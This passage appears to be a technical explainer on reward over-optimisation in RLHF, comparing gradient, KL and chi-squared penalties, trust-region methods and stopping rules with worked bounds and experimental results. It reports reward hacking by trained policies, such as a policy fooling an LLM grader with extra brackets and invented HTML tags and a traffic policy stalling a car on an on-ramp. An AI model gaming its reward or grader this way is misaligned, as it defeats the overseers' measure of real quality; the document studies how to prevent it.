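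The evidence that gradient norm tracks reward accuracy comes mainly from one run, in which a 1-billion-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts and the reference policy was periodically reset to the current one. For each checkpoint, Ackermann and colleagues tried 32 small random changes to the parameters and recorded the largest fall in proxy reward as its sharpness. They also measured the reward model's preference loss on new responses labelled by a gold reward model. After each reset the gradient norm jumped and then declined, and both sharpness and preference loss declined with it. Ackermann and colleagues give no correlation coefficient. All three quantities followed the cycle of resets, so the run can't show whether a smaller gradient norm caused the better accuracy.

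A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it varied the penalty directly. Increasing the penalty on a 0.5-billion-parameter model lowered the preference loss on the policy's responses. With a strong penalty, the loss ended below its starting value, so the reward model became more accurate on the trained policy than it had been on the initial one. This effect did not appear with a KL penalty or with reference resets.

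### Gradient regularisation against a KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, by how often a judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. They tried several strengths of each penalty for most model sizes.

| Model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
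| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty did best at every model size, though by less than two points for the smaller models. In two more runs of the whole pipeline with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it again beat the KL penalty, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Its advantage over both the KL penalty and reference resets was larger with weaker reward models, and resets did slightly better than the gradient penalty with the strongest one.

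All of these runs had some access to the true reward. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and judged the final answers, and Ackermann and colleagues also used its judgements to decide when to stop training. The table therefore compares the methods near their best points and doesn't show whether quality would have fallen with more training.

The differences were larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when another language model graded the answers:

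| Grader and policy size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Fixed rules, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rules, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The percentages are true accuracy on test questions. Without a penalty, the larger policy ended up far worse than it started, even though the grader could see the correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues saw the smaller policy fool the grader by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the gradient norm increased as this began. They took conservative penalty strengths from the earlier experiments without tuning them for these tasks, though they tried two learning rates for the gradient penalty and kept the better one. A better-chosen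 KL penalty might therefore have narrowed the gap.

### Flat but wrong

The theory is difficult to apply to text because it needs a distance between responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in the language model's internal representations, where responses with similar meanings should be close together. But in mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The true reward then changes abruptly, so a proxy that also changes abruptly may be right. The gradient penalty still improved results on mathematics tasks, so the assumption that the true reward changes gradually may matter more for the proof than for the method.

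A more serious gap is that a proxy can be wrong without being steep. In the answer-length example, proxy B has a slope of 0.5 in the wrong direction, while the true reward has a slope of 1 at the current length. Because the proxy is flatter than the true reward there, comparing nearby pairs does not flag it, but every step that follows it lowers the true reward. A reward model with a mild, steady preference for longer answers could do the same.

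Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy reward could have wrong maxima that are also flat, though they didn't observe this in their experiments and don't know of any such rewards. They warn that with such a reward, gradient regularisation could itself cause reward hacking, and monitoring the gradient norm would be misleading.

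## What do the trust regions already used in reinforcement learning protect against?

The trust regions commonly used in reinforcement learning satisfy the two matching conditions, but the function they match is the average proxy reward. They keep each update close to the policy that generated the latest batch of responses, because estimates from that batch become unreliable once the policy has changed. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the fixed reference policy, and only this second limit concerns the reward model's accuracy.

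A training run can use both, and trainers often measure both in KL divergence, which makes them easy to confuse.

### The TRPO bound

Generating responses takes a lot of computation, so trainers usually take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the batch no longer comes from the current policy. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, limits the error from this mismatch.

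Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the batch and $\pi$ the policy in training. A response has up to $T$ tokens, the words or word pieces that the model produces one at a time. For each token, $\rho_t$ is the probability that $\pi$ gives it, divided by the probability that $\mu$ gave it. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the TRPO bound to language models, starting from an exact formula for the change in average proxy reward $J$:

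$$J(\pi)-J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\hat r(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\,\rho_{t+1}\cdots\rho_T\Big].$$

The factors after $(\rho_t-1)$ account for changes in the later tokens. The surrogate $L_\mu(\pi)$ leaves them out:

$$L_\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\hat r(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big].$$

Suppose a response is two letters, each A or B with equal probability, and the reward model scores AA as 1 and every other response as 0. Raising the probability of A to 0.6 at both positions raises the average proxy reward from 0.25 to 0.36, a gain of 0.11. The surrogate predicts a gain of $0.25\times(0.2+0.2)=0.10$. If the probability rises only to 0.55, the gain is 0.0525 and the prediction is 0.05, so halving the change cuts the error to a quarter, from 0.01 to 0.0025.

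The error shrinks this way because it comes from changes at two positions multiplied together. Let $D$ be the largest total variation distance at any position, meaning the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. The change at token $t$ contributes a factor of at most $2D$, and the changes in the remaining $T-t$ tokens contribute at most $2(T-t)D$. If no reward exceeds $\xi$ in size, adding up the errors gives

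$$J(\pi)-J(\mu) \ \ge\ L_\mu(\pi) - 2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2.$$

In the example the penalty is 0.04, so the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.06.

That guarantee applies only to the reward in the formula. Suppose people prefer every other response to AA, so that the true reward is 0 for AA and 1 for the rest. The same update then lowers the average true reward from 0.75 to 0.64. The surrogate was accurate for the proxy reward, but the bound has no term for the difference between the proxy and true rewards.

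Even for the proxy reward, the guarantee is weak on long responses. With 1,000 tokens and rewards of at most 1, keeping the penalty below 0.1 requires $D$ to be below about 0.0002. Limits used in practice are nearer 0.15, where the penalty is about 45,000. Qi and colleagues add a second bound, whose penalty is $4\xi$ times the average total variation distance summed over the response. This penalty is much smaller for long responses. However, the surrogate's predicted gain is at most $2\xi$ times the same sum, so the bound can limit the damage from an update but can never guarantee an improvement.

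TRPO itself makes further approximations. As *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* describes it, the method replaces the surrogate with a linear function and the KL limit with a quadratic one, then solves

$$\max_d\ g^T d \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\, d^T H d \le \delta.$$

Here $d$ is the change in the policy's parameters, $g$ is the surrogate's gradient and $H$ is the curvature of the KL divergence. $H$ describes how quickly the policy's behaviour changes, whereas the curvature matrix in SQP describes the function being optimised. TRPO also keeps the radius $\delta$ fixed throughout training.

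### PPO clipping as a rough substitute

Computing with $H$ is difficult for large models. PPO replaces the explicit limit with a rule for each sampled token. Let $A_t$ be the token's advantage, an estimate of how much better it was than the policy's average choice. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2. A token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. This removes the incentive to push that token further, but it doesn't forbid the move, and updates for other tokens can still cause it.

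The total variation distance at a position is half the average of $|\rho_t-1|$ over the tokens that $\mu$ might produce. PPO checks $|\rho_t-1|$ for only the one token that $\mu$ did produce. Qi and colleagues show that this token's ratio can be a misleading measure of how much probability has moved. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. But PPO allows a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves 19% of the probability, because the ratio is 0.81.

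According to *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), if every possible token's ratio stayed within the clipping range, the KL divergence at each position would be at most about $\epsilon^2/2$, which is 0.02 nats for $\epsilon=0.2$. If every position in a 500-token response reached that limit, the divergence would still add up to about 10 nats in one batch.

### How small updates add up

The KL divergence between a policy and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so for small changes it grows with the square of the distance moved. If 100 updates of 0.001 nats each go in the same direction, the policy moves 100 times as far as in one update, so the KL divergence is 10,000 times as large, or 10 nats. By the best-of-n formula, choosing the best of 60,000 samples gives the same KL divergence. If the updates go in random directions, their squared distances add, and the total is only about 0.1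 nats.

The square law is exact at any distance for a policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. The table gives the average total KL divergence for such a policy, in nats, when each update has a KL divergence of 0.001 nats. In the middle column, one fifth of each update's length is in a common direction and the rest is random.

| Updates | All random | One fifth in common | All in common |
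|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 41 | 1,000 |

The square law is only approximate for language models, and it is less accurate at large distances. Still, the middle column suggests why a fixed reward model is a particular concern. Sampling noise pushes the policy in a different direction with each batch, but a reward model that overrates long answers pushes it towards longer answers every time.

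Making each update smaller is an inefficient way to limit the policy's total movement. Under the square law, guaranteeing at most 10 nats after 1,000 updates requires limiting each update to 0.00001 nats. If the updates turned out to be random, the policy would move only 0.01 nats in the whole run. Clipping alone does not prevent over-optimisation either, since Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty still over-optimised.

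### A ratio test with the wrong reward

*A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework* adds the actual-to-predicted ratio to TRPO and measures the actual gain on new samples from the proposed policy. It proves that this ratio approaches 1 as the radius shrinks, provided the policy can set every action's probability separately and is not already optimal.

Because average rewards are noisy, the practical version adds the standard deviation of the total reward to the predicted gain before dividing the actual gain by it. If the predicted gain is 10, the actual gain 8 and the standard deviation 30, the ratio is 0.2 instead of 0.8. After a rejection, the algorithm collects more samples from the current policy, so its next estimate is more accurate. After four rejections in a row, it accepts the best of the rejected policies.

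On nine simulated robot tasks, the method beat or roughly matched TRPO and PPO. Its best average reward on HalfCheetah, a running task, was 2,985, compared with 1,406 for TRPO and 1,816 for PPO. However, these experiments set the acceptance threshold at zero. Since the denominator is normally positive, the test then depends only on whether the measured reward rose, regardless of the size of the prediction.

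The simulator's reward defines success in those tasks, so measuring it again tests whether the update helped. With a reward model, the same procedure would compare predicted and measured proxy reward. In the two-letter example, ignoring noise, the ratio is $0.11/0.10 = 1.1$. The algorithm would accept the update and probably enlarge the region, even though the true reward fell by 0.11.

### Trust regions redesigned for language models

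Several papers from 2025 and 2026 replace PPO's clipping with a better measure of how far each update moves the policy. Their experiments mainly use mathematics and code problems, whose answers a program can check. Their usual baseline is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a PPO variant that estimates advantages by comparing each response with others to the same prompt.

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) limits the KL divergence between the old and new distributions at every token position. When an update exceeds the limit, the method replaces the new distribution with the nearest one inside it, which is a weighted blend of the old and new log-probabilities. For example, if an update raises a token's probability from 50% to 90% and the limit is 0.05 nats, the method reduces it to about 66%. Unlike clipping, this keeps the gradient information from the tokens it restrains.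 The method needs little extra computation because storing the 5 to 10 most likely tokens at each position usually covers 99.999% of the probability. Success rates were generally 3 to 10 percentage points higher than with clipping in mathematics, and 7 to 18 points higher in code.

Qi and colleagues keep PPO's one-sided rule but replace the ratio with an estimate of the distance between the two distributions. The simplest estimate is the change in the sampled token's probability. With a limit of 0.15, the method stops the token that fell from 0.99 to 0.80 from falling further, but allows the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01.

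Their experiments also show that this kind of limit protects against collapse during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods with no trust region collapsed, even at very low learning rates. One cause was that the software generating the responses and the software training the model gave slightly different probabilities for the same parameters, and the gap grew during training. At most 0.5% of updates caused most of the damage. Blocking only the updates that cut a penalised token's probability by more than 0.5 prevented the collapse.

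The reference point for measuring distance also mattered. Training collapsed when Qi and colleagues measured distance from probabilities recomputed by the training software instead of the probabilities that had generated the responses. By the same reasoning, a limit meant to keep a reward model accurate should apply to the distance from the policies that produced its training comparisons.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets tighter limits early in a response, because an early change affects every token after it, and adds a cumulative budget. Suppose the limit per token is 0.15 and the budget grows by 0.015 with each token. Ignoring the position weights, if the first ten tokens have each moved by 0.02, the eleventh may move by only $0.15 + 0.15 - 0.20 = 0.10$. On competition mathematics, the largest model trained this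 way scored 54.8%, compared with 49.2% for the method of Qi and colleagues. Shuffling the position limits within each response reduced the benefit, so their order matters. The budget resets with each response, so it does not accumulate over training.

*EPIC* also uses the ratios of all the tokens generated so far. If 50 consecutive tokens each have a ratio of 1.05, PPO clips none of them, but the whole passage has become about 11 times as likely. Li and colleagues multiply the ratios into a single ratio $\rho$ for the passage and limit $\rho - 1 - \log\rho$, whose average under the old policy is exactly the KL divergence. With their settings and an average token probability of 0.8, the upper limit on the passage's ratio would be about 1.6. The method clips individual samples, so it doesn't enforce an exact KL limit. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and three runs, the method scored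 39.3%, compared with 28.7% for GRPO and 35.5% for the best other baseline in the main comparison. Each batch was used for eight updates, which makes old samples a serious problem.

All four methods measure distance from the policy that produced the current batch, and that policy changes with every batch. Becker and colleagues state that they don't constrain updates to a fixed reference. These trust regions therefore don't limit how far the policy can move in total over a run.

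Qi and colleagues also tried their method with a learned reward. By step 150, the reward-model score had reached 51.3, compared with 45.2 for GRPO at step 450. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an outside test in which a language model judges open-ended answers, the policy's length-adjusted win rate had risen from 59% to 81%. The reward-model score then rose to 70.3 by step 450, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues call this reward hacking and report the result from step 150. The better trust region made optimisation faster and more stable but didn't prevent over-optimisation.

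### Dropping the KL penalty

Some recent training recipes for mathematics and code omit the reference penalty, as do the objectives of the four methods above. If a program checks the final answer against a known solution, the check should be equally accurate however far the policy has moved, so the main reason for the penalty no longer applies. Keeping the penalty would still restrict the policy's movement.

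The KL penalty limits improvement most on hard problems. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta=0.1$, if the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the best policy solves it 96% of the time. If the reference policy solves it once in a million attempts, the best policy solves it only 2% of the time. Solving the easier problem every time would require a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats from the reference policy, so a large divergence can be a sign of success.

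This argument depends on the check being right, but a test suite can miss bugs, and a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. The argument is much weaker for a learned reward, because the policy can move towards responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. In Ackermann and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, a KL penalty greatly helped the 1.5-billion-parameter policy when a language model graded the answers, but not when fixed rules did.

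Keeping the penalty is useful only if the reference policy resembles the source of the reward model's training data. A ready-made reward model may have learned from other models' responses, so its scores could be unreliable even at the start of training. Periodically resetting the reference policy also weakens this resemblance, because the policy being trained can then drift away from that data in stages.

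*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the penalty with another safeguard when the reward is learned. The method considers every set of rewards within a total distance $\delta$ of the proxy's scores for a prompt. It chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best policy for the same rewards. If two responses have proxy rewards of 1 and 0.8 and $\delta$ is 1, the method chooses them with probabilities of 60% and 40%, whereas maximising the proxy reward alone would always choose the first. In practice, the method adds a bonus to the reward during training and uses KL divergence only to help set $\delta$.

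Its peak gold reward was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more conventional robust method, which maximises the worst-case reward, reached only 0.79. A safeguard against reward error therefore doesn't have to be a distance penalty, but choosing $\delta$ still requires judging how wrong the reward model might be.

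## Can a limit on distance from the reference policy guarantee real improvement?

A limit on distance from the reference policy can guarantee real improvement, but only for short moves, and only if the trainer knows how large the reward model's errors usually are on the reference policy's responses. Trainers can estimate the standard deviation of those errors from labelled responses, and knowing it partly makes up for not knowing how fast the errors grow with distance.

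### A bound from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality

For a single prompt, let $e(y)$ be the reward error of response $y$, and let $w(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be how many times likelier the response has become. Write $\bar e$ for the average error under the reference policy. When the policy moves from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to $\pi$, the average error changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)(e-\bar e)\big].$$

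The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-squares. For $e-\bar e$, the root-mean-square is $\sigma_e$, the standard deviation of the reward error under the reference policy. For $w-1$, it is the square root of the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w]-1.$$

The true gain is the proxy gain plus the change in average error, so

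$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \text{proxy gain} - \sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

Chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses much more heavily than KL divergence does. A response that has become 1,000 times more likely enters the chi-squared average as 1,000, but enters the KL average as $\log 1{,}000$, or about 6.9.

To estimate $\sigma_e$, the trainer draws held-out responses from the reference policy, asks people to rate them on the reward model's scale, and takes the standard deviation of the differences between their ratings and the model's scores. Inconsistent ratings inflate the estimate, which makes the bound more conservative. If the errors are roughly normal, 200 ratings are usually enough to estimate $\sigma_e$ to within about 10%.

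When a move is already short, shortening it further doesn't help, because the penalty term and the proxy gain shrink at the same rate. The same inequality limits the proxy gain to the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If $\sigma_e$ is as large as that standard deviation, the bound can't guarantee real improvement for any policy, however close it is to the reference.

### How far the guarantee reaches for best-of-n

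Best-of-n sampling gives exact numbers. A response at percentile $u$ of the proxy scores, written as a fraction, becomes $nu^{n-1}$ times likelier. Averaging the square of this over all percentiles gives $n^2/(2n-1)$, and subtracting 1 gives

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}.$$

Tied scores and repeated responses can only lower this value.

Suppose the proxy scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward error has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the error were normal noise unrelated to true quality, this reward model would correctly rank 83% of random pairs.

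| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy gain | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 1.81 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 2.07 | 3.91 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 5.59 | −0.45 |

The guarantee for best-of-n peaks at $n=8$, about 1.2 nats from the reference policy, and falls to zero just before $n=40$, at 2.7 nats. Gao and colleagues took best-of-n to 10 nats, where the bound in this example would be about −82. No other policy could have a guarantee much higher than best-of-8's. The highest possible is 0.53, for a policy that drops every response scoring less than 0.25 above the average and weights the others by how far they exceed that threshold.

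Halving the reward model's error to 0.25 raises the best guarantee to about 1.1 and keeps the guarantee positive up to about 250 samples, or 4.5 nats.

A negative guarantee means that the true reward could fall, not that we should expect it to. If the error is noise unrelated to true quality, the true gain at $n=64$ is 1.76. But the guarantee must hold for every pattern of errors with the same standard deviation. In the worst pattern for $n=64$, the errors are below 0.14 for the lower-scoring 95% of responses, and the reward model overrates the top 1% by about 3 to 5.6. The true reward then falls by exactly 0.45.

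Long responses make the bound harder to use, because $1+\chi^2$ multiplies across tokens while KL divergence adds. Suppose training changes token probabilities by a typical 10%, independently at each of 500 positions. The KL divergence is about 2.5 nats, but $1+\chi^2$ is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. With $\sigma_e=0.5$, the proxy reward would have to rise by about 6 before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

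Rare errors can also make the estimate of $\sigma_e$ inaccurate. If a reward model overrates one response in 10,000 by 50 and is otherwise exact, its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Nine times out of ten, a sample of 1,000 responses would include no overrated response, and the trainer would then estimate $\sigma_e$ as zero.

### Why a KL limit promises less

Rare errors matter even more when the limit is on KL divergence. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target average proxy reward and any positive KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

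Their construction moves a little probability onto responses with extreme scores. Suppose that under the reference policy the proxy reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for any $t$ above 1, and that all the extreme scores are errors. A new policy gives 1% of its probability to responses scoring above 1,000 and keeps the relative probabilities of all other responses the same. The responses above 1,000 score 1,500 on average, so the average proxy reward rises by about 15. The reference policy produces such responses with probability one in a billion, but the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. Raising the threshold to a million and lowering the 1% to 0.001% gives the same gain at 0.0003 nats. The true reward hardly changes, unless the favoured responses are catastrophically bad.

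These two policies have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million, so a chi-squared limit would exclude both. Such a limit isn't a complete defence, because the Cauchy-Schwarz bound requires a finite $\sigma_e$. If the chance of exceeding $t$ were $1/t^{1.5}$, the standard deviation would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues point out that these policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem.

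If the errors have light tails, a KL limit restricts how much the average error can change. For normal errors the change is at most $\sigma_e\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$. In the best-of-n example this guarantees a gain of at least 1.08 at $n=64$, where the chi-squared bound gave −0.45. KL divergence is the more useful measure for a trainer who can be sure that the tails are light, but the tails are the hardest part of the error distribution to check with a sample.

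Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, had heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores were mostly close to normal, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chat model but would gain only about 0.02 in reward. These results are somewhat reassuring about these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the tests measured rewards rather than the errors in them.

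Light-tailed reward errors don't prevent over-optimisation by themselves. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward indefinitely if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is itself light-tailed but has no upper limit. Real policies over-optimise anyway, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that this is because reward errors depend on response quality.

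One of their examples has normal true rewards with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with a variance of 4. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses have it, so they supply nearly all the highest proxy scores. Selecting harder then pushes the average true reward towards 1 instead of raising it indefinitely. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the selected responses crowd towards the top of the noisy range.)

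### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation $c$ between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the gain in proxy reward and $\Delta$ the gain in true reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. For any positive correlation, they prove that

$$\Delta \ \ge\ \frac{1}{c}\left(\hat\Delta - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

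The proof applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the standardised proxy reward minus $c$ times the standardised true reward, which has variance $1-c^2$. When the error is noise unrelated to true quality, the result matches the earlier bound. In that case, the best-of-n example has a correlation of $c = 0.87$, so $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ is 0.5.

A reward model that is accurate on the reference policy's responses meets the condition. If its mean squared error is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least $1-\epsilon$.

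The bound is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that maximises the bound can't be worse than the reference, but it may be no better. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive. A cleverer proof couldn't certify more policies from the same information, because for any policy with a negative bound, some true reward with the same correlation would fall.

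They tested chi-squared and KL penalties in four realistic environments, plus a small grid world:

- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. Without a penalty, a controlled car stops on the on-ramp forever so that motorway traffic can flow freely.
- In pandemic control, the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In blood-glucose control, the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin, and the true reward measures the patient's health.
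- In RLHF, a 70-million-parameter reward model is the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one provides the true reward.

In the first three, a policy's actions affect which situations it meets later. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared penalties on the actions alone with penalties on the "occupancy measure", which is how often the policy reaches each situation or takes each action there. The theorem uses the occupancy measure. In RLHF the model gives one response to each prompt, so the two kinds of penalty are the same.

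| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

The figures are median true rewards over five runs, using the best penalty strength and the better version of each occupancy penalty. Optimising the proxy without a penalty led to very poor true rewards in every environment. Penalising occupancy made a large difference in glucose control, where giving slightly less insulin each time can leave a patient far outside the healthy range. The advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller, and KL did better in the pandemic environment.

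The chi-squared penalty was easier to tune than the KL penalty in RLHF. It produced policies that beat the reference policy at five penalty strengths spanning a hundredfold range, while the KL penalty did so at only two, which differed by a factor of about three. At the best strengths, a language-model judge preferred the chi-squared policies to the reference in 52% to 54% of comparisons, and the KL policies in 12% to 54%. The low figure for KL came from one of its five runs, which over-optimised badly.

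These experiments support using the penalty more than they support the guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the methods at penalty strengths they could identify only by measuring the true reward. Outside RLHF, they estimated the divergence with a network trained to tell the two policies apart. To keep training stable, they clipped the network's contribution and discarded the most extreme 1% of values at each end when averaging. But the theorem depends on those extreme values, because a few very large ratios can account for most of the chi-squared divergence.

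### Building chi-squared into preference training

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds the same kind of protection to DPO. DPO treats $\beta\log w$ as a response's reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The paper replaces $\log w$ with $w+\log w$, which is equivalent to penalising chi-squared and KL divergence together.

This change greatly reduces how much the policy can raise the probability of a single high-scoring response. Suppose a rare response has a reward of 1, all the others have a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The best policy under a KL penalty makes the rare response about 22,000 times more likely, while the best policy under the combined penalty makes it about 9 times more likely.

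Their theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy $\pi^*$. With $m$ comparisons and a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{(1+\chi^2)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\chi^2$ is the distance of $\pi^*$ from the reference policy, $R$ is the largest true reward, $V$ limits the rewards that the candidate policies imply, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates and $\delta$ is the chance of failure. The trained policy can therefore compete with any policy that the comparisons cover well. For ordinary DPO, the known guarantees require the data to cover every candidate policy, including bad ones that the reward might wrongly favour.

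The theorem is more useful for showing how the data requirement scales than for calculating it. If $R$ is 3, the exponential factor alone multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 160,000. The theorem also assumes that one of the candidates is exactly the best policy for the true reward under the combined penalty, and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Under these assumptions, the remaining errors come from limited data and shrink as $m$ grows. If the people comparing responses consistently mistake length for quality, more comparisons won't correct that error.

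Best-of-n sampling can also be made less aggressive. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a version that chooses among the $n$ candidates at random, with higher probability for those with higher proxy rewards. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large $n$, and the randomised version declined less.

The worst-case bounds are also loose. For ordinary best-of-n, the bound on the shortfall from the best possible policy includes the largest reward error divided by the square root of the reference policy's probability of producing the response the proxy scores highest. If that probability is one in 10,000 and the largest error is 0.1, this term is 10. The bound is then uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1, because the shortfall can't exceed 1.

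### Stopping by angle

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use similar geometry to decide when to stop training. They represent a policy by its occupancy measure. The average reward is a linear function of that measure, so the proxy and true rewards each increase fastest in a fixed direction. Their stopping rule assumes that the trainer knows an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between these two directions.

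At first the policy can move straight up the proxy's slope. If $\theta$ is below 90°, this also raises the true reward. But probabilities can't go below zero, so the policy eventually reaches a boundary and has to turn along it. Suppose its path is now at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's uphill direction. The true reward's uphill direction could be another $\theta$ away, and if $\varphi+\theta$ exceeds 90° the true reward may be falling. This happens when $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$, so the rule is to stop when

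$$\frac{\text{proxy gain from the next update}}{\text{length of the update}} \ <\ \sin\theta \times \text{the proxy's steepest slope}.$$

Training stops once the proxy rises at less than half its steepest rate if $\theta=30°$, or less than 87% of that rate if $\theta=60°$. If the proxy's rate of improvement only declines along the path, this stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path.

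A correlation is also the cosine of an angle. In the best-of-n example, the correlation of 0.87 corresponds to an angle of 30°, whose sine is the 0.5 that multiplied $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This angle isn't interchangeable with Karwowski and colleagues' $\theta$, because the correlation gives more weight to responses that the reference policy often produces, whereas they weight every situation and action equally. For a language model, nearly all possible responses are nonsense that the reference policy would never produce, so labels on its normal output couldn't determine $\theta$.

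Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial problems, such as grid worlds and randomly generated environments, where they could set the true reward and calculate the angle. Without the rule, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented this every time, but it reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the type and size of environment.

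That is a large loss when about four runs in five would have had no fall at all. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle might decrease, even if most would continue to rise. The loss was smaller when $\theta$ was small, but if the real angle exceeds $\theta$, the policy can end up as badly over-optimised as one trained without the rule.

Karwowski and colleagues accept that the rule can do worse than ordinary training, and recommend it mainly where avoiding over-optimisation is essential. They also suggest gathering more information about the true reward when the rule stops training, which could reduce the angle enough for training to continue.

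## Can actual and predicted improvement be compared during training?

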